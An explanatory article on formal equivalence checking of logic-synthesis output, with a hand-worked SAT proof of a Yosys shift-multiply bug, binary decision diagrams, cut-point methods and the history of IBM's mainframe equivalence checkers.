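# Formal equivalence checking and the cost of trusting automated logic synthesis

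## What logic synthesis does and what an equivalence checker compares

Logic synthesis automatically translates a chip description into a list of connected logic gates that meets targets for speed, area and power. Equivalence checking uses mathematical proof to decide whether two descriptions of a circuit give the same outputs for every allowed input. Chip designers use one program to produce the gates, then another to compare the gates with the description they wrote.

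Nobody can read all the gates of a large chip, so a designer who accepts them is trusting the synthesis program, a check on its output, or both. *Why Your FPGA Synthesis Flow Requires Verification*, an article in Semiconductor Engineering, says equivalence checkers played a key part in making synthesis mainstream. The article also promotes a checker sold by OneSpin, so its claim needs testing against the history of the industry.

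### From a description to gates

Designers usually describe a digital chip at the register-transfer level (RTL), in a language such as Verilog or VHDL. An RTL description specifies what each register holds after each clock cycle. The clock is a signal that switches steadily between 0 and 1. At each rise, called a clock edge, a register stores the value on its input and holds it until the next edge. The logic between registers has no memory, so its outputs depend only on its present inputs.

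A two-input selector followed by a register is about the smallest useful example. In Verilog:

```verilog
module select2 (input clk, a, b, s, output reg q);
  always @(posedge clk)
    q <= s ? b : a;
endmodule
```

The second line means "at each rising edge of the clock". The expression `s ? b : a` equals `b` when `s` is 1 and `a` when `s` is 0, so after each rising edge `q` holds the input that `s` selected. The code doesn't specify which gates select the input.

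A netlist settles that. It is a list of gates and registers and the wires that connect them, and for the selector it could look like this:

```verilog
module select2 (input clk, a, b, s, output q);
  wire ns, t0, t1, d;
  INV  g1 (.A(s), .Y(ns));
  AND2 g2 (.A(a), .B(ns), .Y(t0));
  AND2 g3 (.A(b), .B(s), .Y(t1));
  OR2  g4 (.A(t0), .B(t1), .Y(d));
  DFF  q_reg (.D(d), .CK(clk), .Q(q));
endmodule
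```

Each line names a component type, labels this instance of it and lists the wires on its pins. Gate `g1` inverts `s`. Gate `g2` lets `a` through only when `s` is 0, `g3` lets `b` through only when `s` is 1, and `g4` ORs their outputs. The register `q_reg` therefore receives d = (a AND NOT s) OR (b AND s).

A synthesis tool starts by translating the Verilog into an initial network of large components, such as adders, selectors and memories. To do this, it works out which parts of the Verilog describe registers and which describe logic.

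The synthesis tool then optimizes the design in several rounds. YosysHQ's *Synthesis starter*, a guide to the open-source tool Yosys, lists steps such as sharing one component between several uses and calculating constant values in advance. Next, the tool breaks large components down into single-bit functions and optimizes again. For instance, if another part of the chip ties `b` permanently to 0, the selector reduces to `a AND NOT s`, which needs two gates instead of four.

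The gates so far are abstract, and the tool has to rebuild the network from a cell library, the chip factory's catalogue of gates and registers it can make. *A primer on digital circuit synthesis*, also from the Yosys documentation, calls this step technology mapping. Different combinations of cells can compute the same function. For example, an inverter and three NAND gates (a NAND gate outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1) can replace the four gates above. Some libraries also contain the whole selector as one cell, such as SkyWater PDK's *sky130_fd_sc_hd__mux2*, which has inputs A0, A1 and S and output X. The tool chooses a version based on the targets for speed, area and power.

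Finally, design tools add scan circuitry, which is used for testing and has nothing to do with the chip's function. After manufacture, a test machine has to find the chips with physical defects, but it has no direct access to registers deep inside them. The tools therefore put a selector in front of each register, which lets the test machine switch the register's input from the normal data to the output of a neighbouring register. This connects the registers in a chain, so the machine can shift values in and out. The original RTL usually contains none of this circuitry. Later programs change the netlist further when they distribute the clock signal and lay the cells out on the silicon.

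### How a netlist comes to differ from its RTL

All of these steps should preserve the chip's function. The University of Cambridge lecture note *Boolean Equivalence Checker* (Greaves, 2008) lists faults in the tools and manual edits to their output among the reasons the function sometimes changes.

A fault in the tool can produce a netlist that is wrong for only a few input combinations. Suppose an optimizer with a bad rewriting rule removes gate `g2` and wires `a` straight to `g4`. The netlist now computes a OR (b AND s), which agrees with the RTL on seven of the eight input combinations. When a = 1, b = 0 and s = 1, the RTL gives 0 and the netlist gives 1.

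Errors can also enter through the synthesis scripts. Engineers usually run synthesis from scripts so that they can repeat it with the same settings after every change, and *A primer on digital circuit synthesis* recommends keeping the scripts under version control like the design itself. YosysHQ's *Getting Started*, a tutorial for the open-source equivalence checker EQY, shows how a single flag can change the circuit. Its example Verilog file contains a correct and a faulty version of one line, and a flag on the command that reads the file determines which version the tool compiles. The flag is there for demonstration, but real designs also use such flags to select between variants. If the synthesis script has the wrong flag, the tool produces a faithful netlist of the wrong variant. An equivalence checker will detect the error only if its own script has the right flag.

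Late in a project, a team may find an error in the RTL after the netlist has already gone through weeks of layout. Engineers then patch the netlist by hand instead of synthesizing again, which the industry calls an engineering change order (ECO). Palepu and Patil (2022), in *Why Sacrifice QoRs?*, a blog post from the design-software company Synopsys, give cost and time as the reasons, and add that such changes often touch complicated logic under deadline pressure. The engineers have to make the same change twice, once in the RTL and once in the gates, and nothing guarantees that the two changes match. According to a textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *Characteristics of Formal Equivalency Verification*, a synthesis flow should preserve equivalence as a matter of course, but a team that edits the netlist by hand must prove it.

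### What the checker compares

An equivalence checker compares two designs, one of which the user chooses as the reference, also called the golden model. The checker assumes the reference is correct and does not verify this. Usually the RTL is the reference and the netlist is the design under test. Synopsys' *Formality User Guide* (2007), the manual for a widely sold checker, recommends using each netlist as the new reference once it has passed, because the tool compares similar designs faster than dissimilar ones.

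The checker compares the two designs piece by piece. It finds the outputs and registers that appear in both, called compare points, and pairs them up, mostly by name. For each pair it collects the logic cones, where a cone is all the gates that feed a compare point, back to the nearest registers or inputs. In the selector, the cone of `q_reg` consists of the four gates `g1` to `g4` and ends at `a`, `b` and `s`. The checker then has to determine whether the two cones in a pair compute the same function. It reasons about the logic and searches for a difference instead of trying every input.

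Cutting both designs at their registers lets the checker replace one question about a chip's behaviour over time with many smaller ones about a single clock cycle. If the registers of both designs start with the same values and each pair of corresponding cones computes the same function, the registers will also match after one cycle, and so after every later cycle. This only works when the registers correspond one to one. According to Semiconductor Engineering, conventional synthesis for custom chips leaves registers in place, while tools that move logic across registers make the check considerably harder.

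The word "allowed" in the definition of equivalence matters when a design leaves some outputs open. A designer may know that some input combination never occurs and mark its output as a "don't care", so that the synthesis tool can pick whichever value uses fewer gates. By default, Synopsys' checker accepts either 0 or 1 in the netlist wherever the reference has a don't care. This makes the comparison asymmetric. In Synopsys' example, one design has a don't care for the input 11 and the other outputs 1 there. The check passes when the first design is the reference but fails when the roles are exchanged. YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* describes a similar rule for EQY, under which the gates' behaviour must be compatible with what the reference permits.

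Scan circuitry needs the same kind of restriction. The netlist behaves differently from the RTL in test mode, so the user has to disable that mode in the checker. Forgetting to do this is the standard example of what Synopsys calls a setup problem, where the check fails although the netlist is correct.

### Three verdicts

A check can end with a proof that the designs are equivalent, with a difference, or with no answer.

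Two designs are equivalent only if every compare point passes. If one fails, the checker reports that the designs differ and supplies a counterexample, an input on which they give different outputs. The EQY tutorial compares NERV, a simple processor, with a rewritten version that merges several shift circuits into one. Both versions are RTL, but the check works the same way for a netlist. EQY divided the design into 44 pieces and, with a deliberate error switched on, failed to prove one of them after 18 seconds. Its counterexample was an instruction that shifts the hexadecimal number E0000000 to the left. Under the processor's rules, only the lowest five bits of the shift amount count, so the number should have shifted by 2, giving 80000000. The faulty version used six bits, shifted by 34 and got zero. With the error switched off, EQY proved the designs equivalent in 21 seconds.

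A "failed" verdict does not always mean the logic is wrong. Synopsys' tool also reports failure when it cannot find a partner for a register in the reference, and missing library models or wrong settings can also cause a failure. Synopsys therefore advises users to rule out setup problems before looking for a logic error.

An inconclusive result means that the checker stopped, usually at a time limit, with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Synopsys' checker reports this as a separate verdict. EQY can mark an attempt on a single piece as unknown, but according to YosysHQ's *EQY Output Directory Format*, it writes "FAIL" for the whole run whenever it has not proved everything, so "FAIL" alone does not imply a counterexample. In *Conformal struggles to resolve abort points (due to complex logic)*, an old post on a user forum, an engineer described using the checker Conformal on a design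 with some 4,000 compare points. It quickly decided all but 40 of them, and all but 17 with extra effort switched on, then stopped. Synopsys' tool finished the same design in an hour to an hour and a half. This is one user's account of one design, but it shows that an inconclusive result can depend on the tool as much as on the circuit.

Equivalence checkers often have trouble with multipliers. For a block the checker can't verify, Synopsys suggests excluding it, proving the rest, and testing the block by conventional simulation. Strictly speaking, this verifies that the designs are equal only if the simulation covers every input, although the manual says the combination is sufficient. A multiplier for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, about 18 billion billion.

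### Why simulation is a weaker check

Gate-level simulation means running test inputs through the netlist and comparing the outputs with those expected. Semiconductor Engineering describes it as the only option the first users of synthesis had. Simulating gates is much slower than simulating RTL, so they reran as many of their RTL tests as they had time for. Passing those tests did not guarantee that the netlist was free of errors.

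A test suite that covers seven of the eight input combinations can fail to detect the selector's missing gate. Testing all eight is easy, but a logic cone with 40 inputs has about 1.1 trillion combinations. Adding more tests may not help if they all resemble each other. No test that only uses shift amounts from 0 to 31 can reveal the NERV error, and those are the amounts that someone writing tests by hand would think of first. An equivalence proof covers all of these cases and requires no test inputs.

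The proof covers only logical values. A separate calculation, static timing analysis, adds up the delays along each path to check whether signals arrive before the next clock edge.

### Equivalence is not correctness

Suppose the designer of the selector wanted `s` = 1 to choose `a` but wrote the two inputs in the wrong order. The synthesis tool translates the line correctly, so the checker finds no difference between the gates and the RTL on any input and reports success. The finished chip still selects the wrong signal, because the checker compares the gates with the RTL and not with what the designer intended.

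Functional verification checks whether the RTL does what its designers intended, using simulation, proofs of particular properties and review. It is a much larger job than equivalence checking and is far from solved. The software vendor Siemens EDA surveys the industry every two years, and its summary paper for this year, *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), puts verification at roughly half of project time across 604 participants. Among those working on custom chips, only 5% reported that their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024, according to Siemens EDA's announcement of the results, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

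These answers come from a survey by a company that sells verification tools, and respondents also blamed firmware, power, timing and security for their failures. Still, logic and functional errors remain a major reason for manufacturing a chip again. Practically every custom-chip team owns an equivalence checker, according to Semiconductor Engineering, but an equivalence check would not have caught any of those errors that were already in the RTL.

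## A worked check: a three-bit circuit that a synthesis tool got wrong

In May 2019 the developers of Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, fixed a bug that had produced a wrong netlist for a circuit with three input bits and one output bit. Herklotz and Wickerson found the bug by feeding randomly generated Verilog to synthesis tools for FPGAs (chips whose logic the user configures after manufacture), and they describe it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools* (2020). The circuit has no registers, so its output is the only compare point, and it has only eight possible inputs. We can therefore follow by hand what a checker does on circuits with thousands of gates.

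```verilog
module top (output y, input [2:0] w);
  assign y = 1'b1 >> (w * 3'b110);
endmodule
```

`3'b110` is the number 6 written in three bits, and `>>` means "shift right". The circuit multiplies `w` by 6 and shifts a single 1 to the right by that many places. The output `y` is 1 only when the shift is zero, because any other shift pushes the 1 out and leaves 0.

Under Verilog's rules, the product of two three-bit numbers in this position has only three bits, so any higher bits are lost. If `w` is 4, the full product is 24, or 11000 in binary. The lowest three bits are 000, so the shift amount is zero and `y` should be 1.

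### The faulty rewrite

Yosys had a rule for circuits that multiply and then shift, which usually come from a different kind of Verilog. For example, a designer may want to pick one group of six bits out of a long word. The direct way to get group number s is to multiply s by 6 and shift the word right by the result. Multiplying by 6 takes gates, but multiplying by 8 takes none, because it only appends three zeros to a binary number. The rule therefore added two unused bits after each group, so that group s started at position 8s instead of 6s, and then shifted by 8s. A rule like this, which replaces a small pattern with a more efficient equivalent, is called a peephole optimization.

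The rule is correct as long as the product keeps all of its bits. Yosys didn't check that, and applied the rule to the circuit above, where the product loses its upper bits. These are the results for all eight inputs:

| w | w in binary | 6w | Lowest three bits of 6w | Correct y | Shift after the rewrite (8w) | Faulty y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 | 000 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | 6 | 110 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
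| 2 | 010 | 12 | 100 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 011 | 18 | 010 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| **4** | **100** | **24** | **000** | **1** | **32** | **0** |
| 5 | 101 | 30 | 110 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 6 | 110 | 36 | 100 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| 7 | 111 | 42 | 010 | 0 | 56 | 0 |

The netlist is wrong only for `w` = 4. Herklotz and Wickerson say the faulty shift for that input is 24, the full product, while the code Yosys used at the time shifts by 32. Both amounts shift the 1 out, so the output is the same.

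### Building the miter

To compare the two circuits, a checker joins them into a miter, which feeds the same inputs to both and outputs 1 exactly when their outputs differ:

```verilog
module miter (input [2:0] w, output m);
  wire y1, y2;
  rtl     u1 (.w(w), .y(y1));
  netlist u2 (.w(w), .y(y2));
  assign m = y1 ^ y2;
endmodule
```

The symbol `^` stands for XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The circuits are equivalent if and only if no input makes `m` equal to 1. Herklotz and Wickerson used an equivalent form of this check, which connects both designs to the same inputs and asserts that their outputs are equal at every clock edge.

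The next step is to write both circuits as gates. Call the bits of `w`, from highest to lowest, w2, w1 and w0. Since 6w = 2w + 4w, the lowest three bits of the product are w0 XOR w1, then w0, then 0. The reference outputs 1 when all of these are 0, and the faulty netlist outputs 1 when all the bits of `w` are 0. That gives four gates:

- p = w0 XOR w1, the highest bit that the product keeps
- r = w0 OR p, which is 1 when the reference shifts by something other than zero
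- n = w0 OR w1 OR w2, which is 1 when `w` is not zero
- m = r XOR n, the output of the miter

Strictly, y1 is NOT r and y2 is NOT n, but inverting both signals doesn't affect whether they differ, so the check can omit the two inverters.

### Turning gates into clauses

A satisfiability (SAT) solver is a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Most solvers require each condition to be a clause, a set of variables or negated variables of which at least one must be true. Converting a formula into clauses through its truth table can make it exponentially longer. Könighofer's *Lecture Notes for Logic and Computability* describes the usual way to avoid this, the Tseitin encoding, which gives each gate's output its own variable and adds a few clauses that relate that variable to the gate's inputs. The number of clauses therefore grows only in proportion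 to the number of gates.

In the table below, ¬ means NOT and ∨ means OR.

| Gate | Clauses |
|---|---|
| p = w0 XOR w1 | (¬p ∨ w0 ∨ w1), (¬p ∨ ¬w0 ∨ ¬w1), (p ∨ ¬w0 ∨ w1), (p ∨ w0 ∨ ¬w1) |
| r = w0 OR p | (r ∨ ¬w0), (r ∨ ¬p), (¬r ∨ w0 ∨ p) |
| n = w0 OR w1 OR w2 | (n ∨ ¬w0), (n ∨ ¬w1), (n ∨ ¬w2), (¬n ∨ w0 ∨ w1 ∨ w2) |
| m = r XOR n | (¬m ∨ r ∨ n), (¬m ∨ ¬r ∨ ¬n), (m ∨ ¬r ∨ n), (m ∨ r ∨ ¬n) |
| The outputs differ | (m) |

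For example, the three clauses for r encode an OR gate. The first two make r equal to 1 whenever w0 or p is 1, and the third makes r equal to 0 when both are 0. The last row of the table requires the outputs to differ, so any solution to all 16 clauses describes a run in which the two circuits disagree. If no solution exists, they never disagree.

### How the solver finds the failing input

The solver starts with the single-variable clause, which sets m to 1. The clauses for m then require r and n to have different values but don't determine which is 1, so the solver has to try a value.

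Suppose the solver sets r to 1. Then n must be 0, which forces w0, w1 and w2 to 0. With w0 and w1 both 0, p is 0. But r = 1 requires w0 or p to be 1, so the clause (¬r ∨ w0 ∨ p) fails. The solver backtracks and sets r to 0.

Now n must be 1, and both w0 and p must be 0. Since p is w0 XOR w1, w1 must also be 0. The clause (¬n ∨ w0 ∨ w1 ∨ w2) can then hold only if w2 is 1. Every clause is now true, so the solver returns w2 = 1, w1 = 0, w0 = 0, which is `w` = 4. A designer can simulate both circuits on this counterexample to confirm the bug.

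The solver needed one choice and one correction, and deduced everything else.

### After the repair

*Do not use shiftmul peepopt pattern when mul result is truncated* (Wolf, 2019) added a condition to the rule, so Yosys now compares the width of the shift amount with the number of bits the rewritten shift needs. In this circuit the rewritten shift needs six bits, three for `w` and three for the appended zeros, but the shift amount has only three. Yosys therefore leaves the multiplication and the shift unchanged.

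Right after this step, the netlist is the same as the reference, so there is nothing to prove. But later steps must turn the multiplication and the shift into gates, and a good optimizer can reduce them to a single gate that outputs 1 when w0 and w1 are both 0. In the miter, n becomes w0 OR w1, and its clauses are (n ∨ ¬w0), (n ∨ ¬w1) and (¬n ∨ w0 ∨ w1).

The solver again tries two cases. If r = 1, then n, w0, w1 and p must all be 0, and the clause (¬r ∨ w0 ∨ p) fails as before. If r = 0, then n must be 1, while w0, p and w1 must be 0. This time the clause (¬n ∨ w0 ∨ w1) fails, because w2 is no longer there to satisfy it. Both cases fail, so the clauses have no solution, which proves that the circuits give the same output on all eight inputs.

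Wolf also added the failing circuit to Yosys's tests, and YosysHQ's test scripts run an equivalence check on a version with an eight-bit output. The same rule later turned out to have another fault, which could let undefined padding bits reach the output. YosysHQ's *Merge pull request #4057 from jix/peepopt_shiftmul_right_padding_fix* repaired this fault and added a SAT check of a circuit that exposes it. It also added the `-verify` option to an older SAT check of the rule, so that a failed proof stops the script with an error instead of letting the test run continue.

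### What random tests would have found

Simulation would probably have caught the three-bit bug as well. One input in eight exposes it, so k random tests all miss it with probability (7/8)^k. That is 26% for ten tests and just under 1% for 35.

Random testing is much less likely to catch the error in a wider circuit. Suppose `w` and the product both have 64 bits. The lowest 64 bits of 6w are all zero only if `w` is 0 or 2⁶³, so the same faulty rewrite gives a wrong output for one input out of 2⁶⁴. A million random tests would include that input with probability 10⁶/2⁶⁴, or about 5 in 10¹⁴.

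Engineers also write tests for special cases. A suite that sets one input bit to 1 at a time would find this bug in 64 tests, but only because the failing input happens to have a simple pattern.

A SAT solver could find the wide bug in the same two steps as the narrow one. Trying r = 1 fails for the same reason as before. Setting r = 0 forces w0 to 0, then w1, and so on up the word until only the top bit can be 1. The number of clauses grows in proportion to the width because multiplying by 6 takes only one addition.

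### Binary decision diagrams

Checkers can also compare two circuits by converting each into a standard form that depends only on the function it computes. The best known is the version of the binary decision diagram that Bryant published in 1986 in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*.

A binary decision diagram is a graph of yes-or-no tests. Each vertex tests one input and has one branch for 0 and another for 1. Every path from the top ends at a 0 or a 1, which is the value of the function for those inputs. Bryant required every path to test the inputs in the same order, and added two rules for simplifying the graph. The first removes a vertex if both its branches lead to the same place, because its test makes no difference. The second merges identical parts of the graph.

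With the three-bit circuit's variables ordered w2, w1, w0, the reference's diagram starts with w1 because the reference doesn't depend on w2. If w1 is 1, the result is 0; otherwise, the diagram tests w0 and gives the opposite of its value. The faulty netlist's diagram has an extra vertex at the top, which tests w2 and leads directly to 0 if w2 is 1. The diagrams differ, so the circuits are not equivalent. After the repair, the netlist has the same diagram as the reference.

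Once a checker has built both diagrams, comparing them is easy because the diagrams are canonical, meaning that each function has exactly one simplified diagram for a given order of the inputs. Bryant proved this by induction on the number of inputs that affect the function. If no input affects it, the function is always 0 or always 1, and its diagram is a single vertex. Any other function's diagram must start by testing the first input that affects the function, since an earlier test would be redundant. Setting that input to 0 or to 1 leaves two functions of fewer inputs, each of which has only one diagram by the induction hypothesis, so the whole diagram is fixed too.

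The difficulty is keeping the diagrams small, and their size can depend heavily on the order of the inputs. One of Bryant's examples is a function of six inputs, grouped into three pairs, that is 1 if both inputs in any pair are 1. The diagram has 8 vertices if the order keeps each pair together, but 16 if the first member of every pair comes before all the second members. For n pairs the numbers are 2n + 2 and 2ⁿ⁺¹, so with 32 pairs the good order needs 66 vertices and the bad one about 8.6 billion.

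Bryant explains the gap by imagining a machine that reads the inputs one at a time. When the pairs stay together, it only has to store the last input and whether it has seen a complete pair. When the pairs are split, it has to store all of the first n inputs until their partners arrive. A diagram has no separate memory, so it needs a different branch for each set of values the machine might have to store.

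Finding the best order is intractable, but a reasonable order is often enough. Bryant tested his method on arithmetic logic units, the parts of a processor that add numbers and combine them bit by bit. The largest had 64-bit inputs, 927 gates and about 2.2 × 10⁴⁰ input combinations. He used the first order he tried, which alternated the bits of the two numbers, and proved that the circuit matched its specification in 96 minutes on a minicomputer. The largest diagram had 2,897 vertices.

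No variable order keeps the diagrams for all of a multiplier's outputs small. If one of the two numbers is a power of two, the multiplier shifts the other number by an amount set by the position of the single 1. Whatever the order, the diagram for some output must store many bits of one number before testing the bits that determine the shift. Bryant used this to prove that for any order, at least one output of an n-bit multiplier needs a diagram with at least 2^(n/8) vertices.

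That bound is only 256 for 64-bit numbers, but the actual diagrams are far larger. Bryant's lecture slides, *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, give 40,563,945 vertices for all the outputs of a 16-bit multiplier, and a growth factor of 2.86 for each additional bit. At that rate, a 32-bit multiplier would need about 800 trillion vertices. Multiplying by a fixed number such as 6 is much easier, since it takes only one addition.

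### Why large checks succeed anyway

Deciding whether two combinational circuits (circuits without registers) are equivalent is co-NP-complete. A yes-or-no question is in the class co-NP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is a counterexample, an input for which the two circuits give different outputs, and a simulator can check it by running both circuits. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. In the worst case, every known method, including SAT solvers and decision diagrams, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

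The worst case assumes the two circuits can be anything. A netlist comes from the RTL through a series of local changes, so the two usually share many internal signals. A checker can prove these signals equal one at a time, starting near the inputs, and use each result in the next proof. Kuehlmann and Krohm published a method of this kind in 1997, and Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues combined it with a SAT solver in *Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification* (2002).

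Their program first rewrites the whole miter as a graph of two-input AND gates, with inverters marked on the wires. Before creating a gate, it checks a table for an existing gate with the same inputs and reuses it if there is one. This alone merges any parts of the two circuits that have the same structure.

Next, the program builds small decision diagrams for the signals, working from the inputs towards the outputs. Two signals with the same diagram compute the same function, so the program merges them even if their gates are different. In the repaired three-bit circuit, the reference computes w0 OR (w0 XOR w1) and the netlist computes w0 OR w1, which have the same diagram. After the merge, the miter compares a signal with itself, so its output is always 0.

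In a larger circuit, one merger often leads to others. Kuehlmann and colleagues give an example in which the program finds two pairs of equal signals inside the miter. After it merges them, the final gates of the two circuits have the same inputs, so the program can merge them with a table lookup alone. It proves the circuits equivalent without building a diagram for the complete miter.

Diagrams that start at the inputs still become too large in deep circuits. The program can then choose an internal signal as a cut point and treat it as a new input that could be either 0 or 1. Diagrams for the logic beyond the cut start there and leave out the logic before it. Kuehlmann and colleagues suggest choosing signals that feed many gates, or signals at the edge of the part that the two circuits share.

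### How a cut can produce a false difference

A cut discards information about which values can occur together. The selector from the previous section shows how this can lead a checker to a wrong result. The selector computes t0 = a AND NOT s and t1 = b AND s, then combines them with an OR gate. Suppose the synthesis tool replaces the OR gate with an XOR gate. The two gates differ only when both inputs are 1. That never happens in the selector, because t0 can be 1 only when s is 0, and t1 only when s is 1. The two circuits are therefore equivalent.

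Now suppose the checker has proved that t0 and t1 each match across the two circuits, and cuts there. It treats them as independent inputs and finds that t0 = t1 = 1 gives 1 for the OR gate and 0 for the XOR gate. This is a false difference, since no values of a, b and s make t0 and t1 both 1.

To find out whether a difference is real, the checker puts back the logic it cut away. The OR and XOR gates differ only when t0 AND t1 is 1. Replacing t0 gives a AND NOT s AND t1, which can still be 1. Replacing t1 as well gives a AND NOT s AND b AND s, which is always 0 because s can't be both 0 and 1, so the circuits are equivalent. If the result could still be 1 after the checker had replaced every cut point, the values of a, b and s that made it 1 would be a real counterexample.

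Cutting a circuit can produce false differences but not false proofs of equivalence, because two circuits that agree for every combination of values at the cut also agree for the combinations that can actually occur. A checker can therefore accept a proof of equivalence from a cut circuit immediately and only has to investigate differences.

Putting logic back can make the diagrams large again, which the cut was meant to avoid. Kuehlmann and colleagues' program replaces one cut point at a time, starting with the smallest diagram and setting aside any that exceed a size limit. If this doesn't produce an answer, the program switches to a SAT search with a limited number of backtracks, then returns to the diagrams with a higher size limit. It alternates between the two methods until one succeeds. If it reaches its overall limits first, the result is inconclusive. This is especially likely for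 multipliers that the synthesis tool has rebuilt to a different design, because there may be few equal signals at which to cut and the diagrams are too large to build without cuts.

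## IBM mainframes: equivalence checking before automatic synthesis

IBM's engineers were already proving gate designs equivalent to higher-level descriptions when people still designed the gates by hand. The 3081, a mainframe computer of the early 1980s, was the first IBM machine to combine this proof with fast simulation and a formal description of the logic. IBM continued to prove equivalence after automatic synthesis took over most of the manual work.

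As IBM's processors grew, older methods became impractical. *Design Automation in IBM* (Case, Correia and colleagues, 1981) lists 9,000 logic circuits in a large IBM processor of the early transistor era, 90,000 in the 3033 and 460,000 in the 3081. IBM used "circuit" to mean a small group of transistors that could serve as a gate or a register. Engineers had often tested a design by building a prototype from older parts, which became difficult once hundreds of circuits shared a chip. Mistakes also cost more to repair. *Logic Synthesis Through Local Transformations* (Joyner, Berman and colleagues, 1981) states that the cost of engineering changes had made it more important for a chip to be correct and less important for it to use few circuits.

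### Roth's VERIFY program

IBM's first checking programs grew out of manufacturing test. To find chips with physical defects, a test engineer needs inputs for which a good chip and a defective one give different outputs. Roth, an IBM researcher, had written a well-known algorithm that finds such inputs. His VERIFY program, published in 1977, applied the same idea to design errors by treating a hand-made circuit as a possibly defective copy of a reference. Case and colleagues point out that a test engineer expects to find a distinguishing input, while someone comparing two designs expects that none exists.

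*State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits* (Breuer and Carlan, 1982), a survey for the US Air Force, explains that VERIFY gives a pair of corresponding outputs opposite values and works backward to the inputs. An example is the selector with the missing gate from the first section, where the reference computes (a AND NOT s) OR (b AND s) and the faulty circuit computes a OR (b AND s).

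Suppose the reference outputs 0 and the faulty circuit outputs 1. For the reference to output 0, both a AND NOT s and b AND s must be 0. The faulty circuit can then output 1 only if a is 1. Since a is 1, s must be 1 to make a AND NOT s equal 0, and b must then be 0 to make b AND s equal 0. The search has reached the inputs without a contradiction, so a = 1, b = 0, s = 1 is a counterexample. To prove two circuits equivalent, the program has to reach a contradiction on every path, both for this pair of output values and for the opposite pair.

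VERIFY needed a gate-level reference, which another program produced by automatically translating a high-level specification. The method relied on this translation being correct. Breuer and Carlan advised engineers to check human designs against automatically generated ones. Engineers using a modern synthesis flow do the reverse, checking the program's gates against a description that a person wrote.

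The translator was easier to trust than a modern synthesis tool because it was not designed to produce an efficient circuit. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Darringer* (2010), Darringer, who later led IBM's synthesis project, recalled writing a program for his doctorate in the 1960s that generated hardware from a description. He estimated that its circuits had at least twice as many gates as they should have. Such a circuit is too wasteful to build, but it can still serve as a reference for checking a hand design. The check would also tend to expose errors in the translator, because its output would differ from a correct hand design. It would miss such an error only if the designer had made the same mistake.

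### Designing the 3081 twice

The 3081's designers first described its logic as flowcharts, in an internal IBM language. A typical chart specified that if a register held a certain value and a certain signal arrived, the machine would carry out a computation, set another register and send further signals. This is essentially a register-transfer description. The designers then worked out the gates by hand and wrote them as a netlist in a second language. According to Darringer, they complained about having to design the machine twice.

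They got much faster simulation in return. IBM had adopted strict rules for the 3081's registers: clock signals controlled when data moved, and test equipment could read and set every register through scan chains. Because the timing was so regular, IBM could check delays separately with static timing analysis. The simulator could then ignore delays and compute only the values at the end of each clock cycle, evaluating the logic in order from one set of registers to the next. Darringer, Davidson and colleagues (2000), in *EDA in IBM*, a history of the company's design software, say this made simulation 10 to 100 times faster than tracking every signal change.

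But simulating the flowcharts didn't test the gates IBM was going to manufacture, so IBM used Boolean comparison to check that the gates matched the flowcharts. A translator based on an algorithm by Roth and Halliwell turned each flowchart into simple, unoptimized gates, which IBM called pseudologic. The checker then compared the pseudologic with the hand-made netlist and, if they differed, reported inputs that showed the difference. Smith, Bahnsen and Halliwell described the method in a 1982 publication.

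### Shannon's expansion

The checker with the most influence at IBM was the Static Analysis System (SAS), which Darringer attributes to Bahnsen. It used Shannon's expansion, a rule that splits a Boolean function into two simpler ones by fixing one input. For a function f with an input x, let f₀ be the function that remains when x is 0 and f₁ the function that remains when x is 1. Then

f = (NOT x AND f₀) OR (x AND f₁).

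Two functions f and g are therefore equal exactly when f₀ = g₀ and f₁ = g₁. A checker can replace one comparison with two smaller ones and repeat this until each comparison is obvious.

The table expands three versions of the selector once, on the input s. The second version replaces the OR gate with an XOR gate, a change the previous section showed to be harmless.

| Circuit | Function | s = 0 | s = 1 |
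|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (a AND NOT s) OR (b AND s) | a | b |
| XOR version | (a AND NOT s) XOR (b AND s) | a | b |
| Missing gate | a OR (b AND s) | a | a OR b |

The XOR version matches the reference in both columns, so one expansion proves them equivalent without the checker choosing values for a and b. The circuit with the missing gate matches only when s is 0. For s = 1, the checker still has to compare b with a OR b. These are equal when a is 0, but when a is 1 the reference gives b and the faulty circuit gives 1, so they differ when b is 0. The counterexample is s = 1, a = 1, b = 0, the same one that VERIFY finds by starting from the outputs.

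### Cut points chosen by the designer

Each expansion can double the number of comparisons, so a function of n inputs may need up to 2ⁿ. SAS kept the problem manageable by letting the designer choose the cut points, the internal signals where the checker divides the comparison.

An output that depends on 30 inputs could have about 1.07 billion cases to check. If 15 of those inputs affect the output only through a single internal signal, cutting the logic at that signal leaves one function of 15 inputs and another of 16, with at most 98,304 cases in total.

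Someone who has just designed the gates by hand can choose the cuts well because they know which wire carries which intermediate result. A badly chosen cut can produce a false difference, which the designer then has to investigate. Darringer and colleagues describe SAS's controls for cut points and related bookkeeping as a simple but powerful way to deal with the inevitable problems of large designs.

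IBM also worked on reducing this manual effort. Bahnsen had written an analyzer that divided the logic into overlapping segments and compared each separately, and other researchers used simulation with random inputs to speed up the comparison. *Functional Comparison of Logic Designs for VLSI Circuits* (Berman and Trevillyan, 2003, a reprint of a paper from the late 1980s) presented a general way to reduce one equivalence question to several easier ones about smaller circuits. It cites a 1976 IBM disclosure by Donath and Ofek on finding matching points automatically. Trevillyan was one of the main developers of IBM's synthesis program.

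### What the proof saved

According to Darringer and colleagues, SAS eliminated the need for functional verification at gate level on large synchronous designs such as the 3081 and a later mainframe, the ES/9000. Once the checker had proved that the gates matched the flowcharts, every result from the fast flowchart simulation also applied to the gates, so the team could skip the slow gate-level simulation.

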